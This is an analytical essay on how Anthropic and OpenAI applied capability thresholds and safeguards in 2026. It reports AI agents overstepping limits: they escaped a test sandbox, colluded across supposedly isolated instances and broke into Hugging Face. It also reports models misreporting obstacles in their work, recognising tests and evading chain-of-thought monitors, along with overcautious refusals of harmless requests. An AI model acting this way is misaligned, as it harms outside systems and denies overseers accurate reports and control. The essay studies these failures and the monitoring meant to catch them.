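Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met based on a forecast, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards once that happens. It plans to log all critical AI development, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test its models' tendencies. If the forecast is too high, Anthropic will have spent money on protections earlier than it needed to. It had acted without proof before, such as when its biology tests gave ambiguous results for a model.

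A company could also use the same kind of forecast to justify releasing its next model without testing it, by predicting that the model will be well below a threshold. If that forecast is wrong, the company has saved the cost of the tests but exposed the public to the danger.

The difference in who pays affects how much doubt a company will tolerate. Suppose that tests cost 1 unit, that they would prevent a harm of 100 units if the model is dangerous, and that the company would bear only 5% of the harm. Skipping the tests is cheaper for the company whenever the chance of danger is below:

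1 / (0.05 × 100) = 20%

For society as a whole, skipping them is worthwhile only when the chance is below:

1 / 100 = 1%

At any probability between 1% and 20%, a company that looked only at its own costs would skip tests that society needs.

Skipping tests also makes the mistake harder to discover, because the company may learn of it only from an accident. A company that adds safeguards too early can keep testing and relax them if it finds that it was wrong.

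Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Experts greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory trial with help from AI. Forecasts of research speed, however, seem to have been too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Anthropic had stopped measuring its progress because of that forecast, nobody outside the company would have learned that the pace had probably doubled.

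### The cost of needless precaution

Safeguards can burden outsiders as well as the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a widely available model with strict safeguards, acknowledges that the company chose a wide safety margin that would block some harmless requests. The model's successor, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably inconvenienced biologists and security engineers without protecting anyone.

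The objection is much more serious when applied to a pause in development. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's first filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to drive its research. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to believe its own argument. The argument may still be right, but this incentive makes outside scrutiny more important. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

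The policy allows for one situation in which pausing would have fewer drawbacks. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. A forecast can also trigger this commitment, but only while Anthropic has a clear lead.

The more a precaution costs, the more likely a forecast must be to justify it. If better monitoring costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth having when the forecast has more than a 1% chance of being right. A pause that costs $40 million and would prevent the same loss needs a chance of more than 40%. A company can therefore start with the cheaper measures while its evidence is weak and save the expensive ones for when it knows more. Anthropic's policy similarly says it may be sensible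 to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

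## OpenAI in 2026: harm that capability levels did not measure

During 2026 OpenAI's models reached both cybersecurity levels in its Preparedness Framework, and the company tightened its security as they did. But in July its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September it held back a new model because of how the model behaved, which neither level measures.

### High and Critical

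OpenAI wrote both levels in April 2025 as descriptions of what a model can do:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Strict security around the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
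| Critical | Without human help, develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI lists several claims that could show that such a model poses low risk. One is that the model can't carry out tasks on its own, which is the inability argument again. The others are that the model applies human values, that it follows instructions, that people or other AI systems would catch it, and that it lacks the access it needs to do harm.

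Propensity appears elsewhere in the framework only in a list of research topics. These include sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. Neither topic has a High or Critical level.

The framework also certifies close relatives of a tested model by capability threshold. If a model is below High, versions that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. A small version of a High model can't use this exemption. It may still avoid a new review if an existing safeguards report covers its risks, but its certification then depends on those safeguards instead of on low ability.

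### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to its system card, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that Astra did not yet have a Critical rating. Astra received that rating on 1 September, and a limited release began two days later.

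OpenAI had already described this approach in May in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. As with Anthropic's biology tests, Astra's strong results left OpenAI without evidence that the model was below the level, but did not prove that the model had reached it.

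The company followed another part of its plan less closely. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. By 18 August 2026 it was working on a rewrite, but it does not appear to have published one before it rated Astra. It described Astra's safeguards in separate posts, so outsiders could not check them against a general standard for Critical models.

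### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown bug and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the incident report it published in August.

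METR investigated independently and published its findings in the same month. It counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on an outside company. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

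Other incidents make it less likely that this one was a freak accident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic found its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The figure of 80 is an allegation that no court has tested.

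### Which premise failed

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Despite the attack, OpenAI may have been right that each model was below the Critical threshold. Astra, the only model then suspected of being Critical, took no part in the attack. The Critical level requires a model to defeat many well-defended systems by itself, and one break-in by hundreds of agents does not prove that ability.

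The number of agents matters because the levels describe the ability of a model, and many copies that share their work can do things that no single copy can. Suppose that a break-in takes three separate discoveries, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone needs all three, so its chance of success is:

0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million

If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.12%. If they share everything they find, each discovery has to be made only once, and the chance becomes:

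(1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.998%

Adding up the agents' separate risks, as nuclear regulators do for small sources of radiation, would give 0.12% and miss nearly all the danger. A safety margin on individual ability would not help much either. If each agent were ten times less likely to make each discovery, the group would still succeed about 34% of the time.

Adding real agents would help less than these figures suggest, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. But the example shows why a test of one agent may reveal little about what 1,200 can do. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should use the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), so they could test a large team of agents, but the framework does not specify how many agents a rating should cover.

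The clearest failure was in the deployment conditions. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not reach the Internet or one another, but they could do both. It also had no monitoring that might have revealed the mistake early, because it had underestimated the model. A company that treats doubts about a model's ability and doubts about its containment as separate may therefore think it has two protections when a single error can defeat both.

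The agents were also being evaluated, and the safeguards for a High model did not clearly cover evaluations. The framework requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but a company could argue that a test is not a deployment. Tests can be unusually risky because, to measure a model's full ability, OpenAI's evaluators use a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests.

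The break-in makes the coverage claim look less secure, because the agents chose a target that nobody had given them. Equally capable agents that stayed within the limits of the test would not have broken into Hugging Face. The attack does not refute the claim as OpenAI would have understood it, however, because the framework is meant to prevent severe harm, on the scale of thousands of casualties, and nothing reported about the attack comes close to that.

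### A model held back for its conduct

In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

That finding is about propensity, and no cyber rating could have replaced it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level a few weeks earlier. In November it also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at that level, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A Critical rating therefore did not prevent a release, and there is no higher level that could have set GPT-6.1 Astra apart.

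The system card reports the newer models' behaviour as well as their ratings. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

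These results are useful, but the framework has no pass mark for them. Readers can look up what GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity means, whereas the card's alignment results have no comparable scale, so readers can't tell how much worse those results would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold this model too.

The loss-of-control tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI calls exploratory, do not solve this problem because they mostly describe what a model could do if it tried. In the middle tier, a model can do sustained work as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. In the highest, it surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. A model that never deceives anyone could therefore share a tier with one that often does.

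### Pauses and closer monitoring

OpenAI first responded to the Astra finding on 7 August by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI announced broader changes on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it carried out smaller runs to learn how the models behaved. New monitoring software checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

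The software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the software detects a concern. OpenAI later built a system called Control Room that can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, so most of any delay would come before someone gives the command.

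The monitoring rule also depends on a capability threshold. It covers training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI must therefore still judge a model's capability correctly to know whether the rule requires monitoring, and a misjudgment of capability had left the July agents unmonitored. A group of agents slightly below the threshold could also remain outside the rule.

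On 20 September a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the Internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Containment had failed again, a month after the company announced that it was strengthening its containment measures.

### From levels to safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI would require the argument earlier, during training. The July and September incidents both show that a model can already affect the outside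 world at that stage.

The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, the way staff run training, and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

A post of 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out different protections for three stages:

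| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Contain the model in an isolated environment |
| Internal deployment | Test its alignment and monitor it closely |
| External deployment | Protect against misuse and misalignment at scale |

IT Home reports that OpenAI concluded from the July attack that isolation alone cannot restrain a highly capable model. Its research environments for training frontier models no longer have live Internet access, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. Once employees start to use a model, it may gain access to the Internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. It intends the safety case process to provide stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this will delay some releases.

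Outside evaluators will check part of that evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months testing these claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
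- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims concern the models' history and behaviour as well as their ability, so an evaluator needs access to training data and internal records to check them. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

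### The rewritten framework

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, none of which is a new framework. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the existing framework's automated tests and expert reviews.

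Nobody outside the company can therefore know whether the new version will keep fixed levels, though the evidence suggests that it will. In the November system card, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models by the old levels. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The shared industry standards that OpenAI proposed soon afterwards also rely on fixed capability levels.

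Under that proposal, a threshold would determine when a developer must make a safety argument, and the argument would have to draw on other evidence. InfoCom reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

### When good conduct needs evidence

The levels did some of what OpenAI designed them to do. The company restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, almost four weeks before its release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times that an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security concerns. The July attack probably contributed to the response, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical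 capabilities* names both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for the August changes. But OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of the finding itself.

OpenAI can also fairly reply that it never expected the levels on their own to deal with misalignment. A High rating requires a separate report on safeguards against a misaligned model. The levels were better suited to misuse, where a person intends the harm and the main question is how much the model can help.

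For misalignment, the value of a capability threshold depends on how low the model's ability is. Let N be the number of tasks a model performs, p the chance that it attempts something seriously harmful during a task, and a the chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. The expected number of successful attempts is:

N × p × a

Suppose a model will perform a million tasks and society will accept at most 0.001 expected successes. Then p × a must be at most one in a billion. If testers see no harmful attempts in n independent tasks, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, by the rule used earlier for disasters over time.

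| Chance that an attempt succeeds (a) | Highest acceptable chance of an attempt per task (p) | Tasks without an attempt needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 | None |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The model in the first row could attempt harm in every task and still meet the limit, so a developer that has established that the model is unable to cause harm needs no evidence that it behaves well. This is the strongest case for a capability certificate, and it may well apply to many small models, but not to a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose developer could not assume that a harmful attempt would fail.

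Better containment can reduce the number of clean tasks a developer needs by lowering a, the chance of success. If safeguards cut a from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 300,000 clean tasks instead of 30 million. But the developer then has to show that the safeguards work against this model, and against many copies of it working together.

Even 30 million clean tasks would be weak evidence if the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. This is a practical concern because GPT-6.2 Astra is increasingly aware of evaluations. Records of the model's behaviour in real work avoid part of the problem, but the company can collect them only after it starts using the model.
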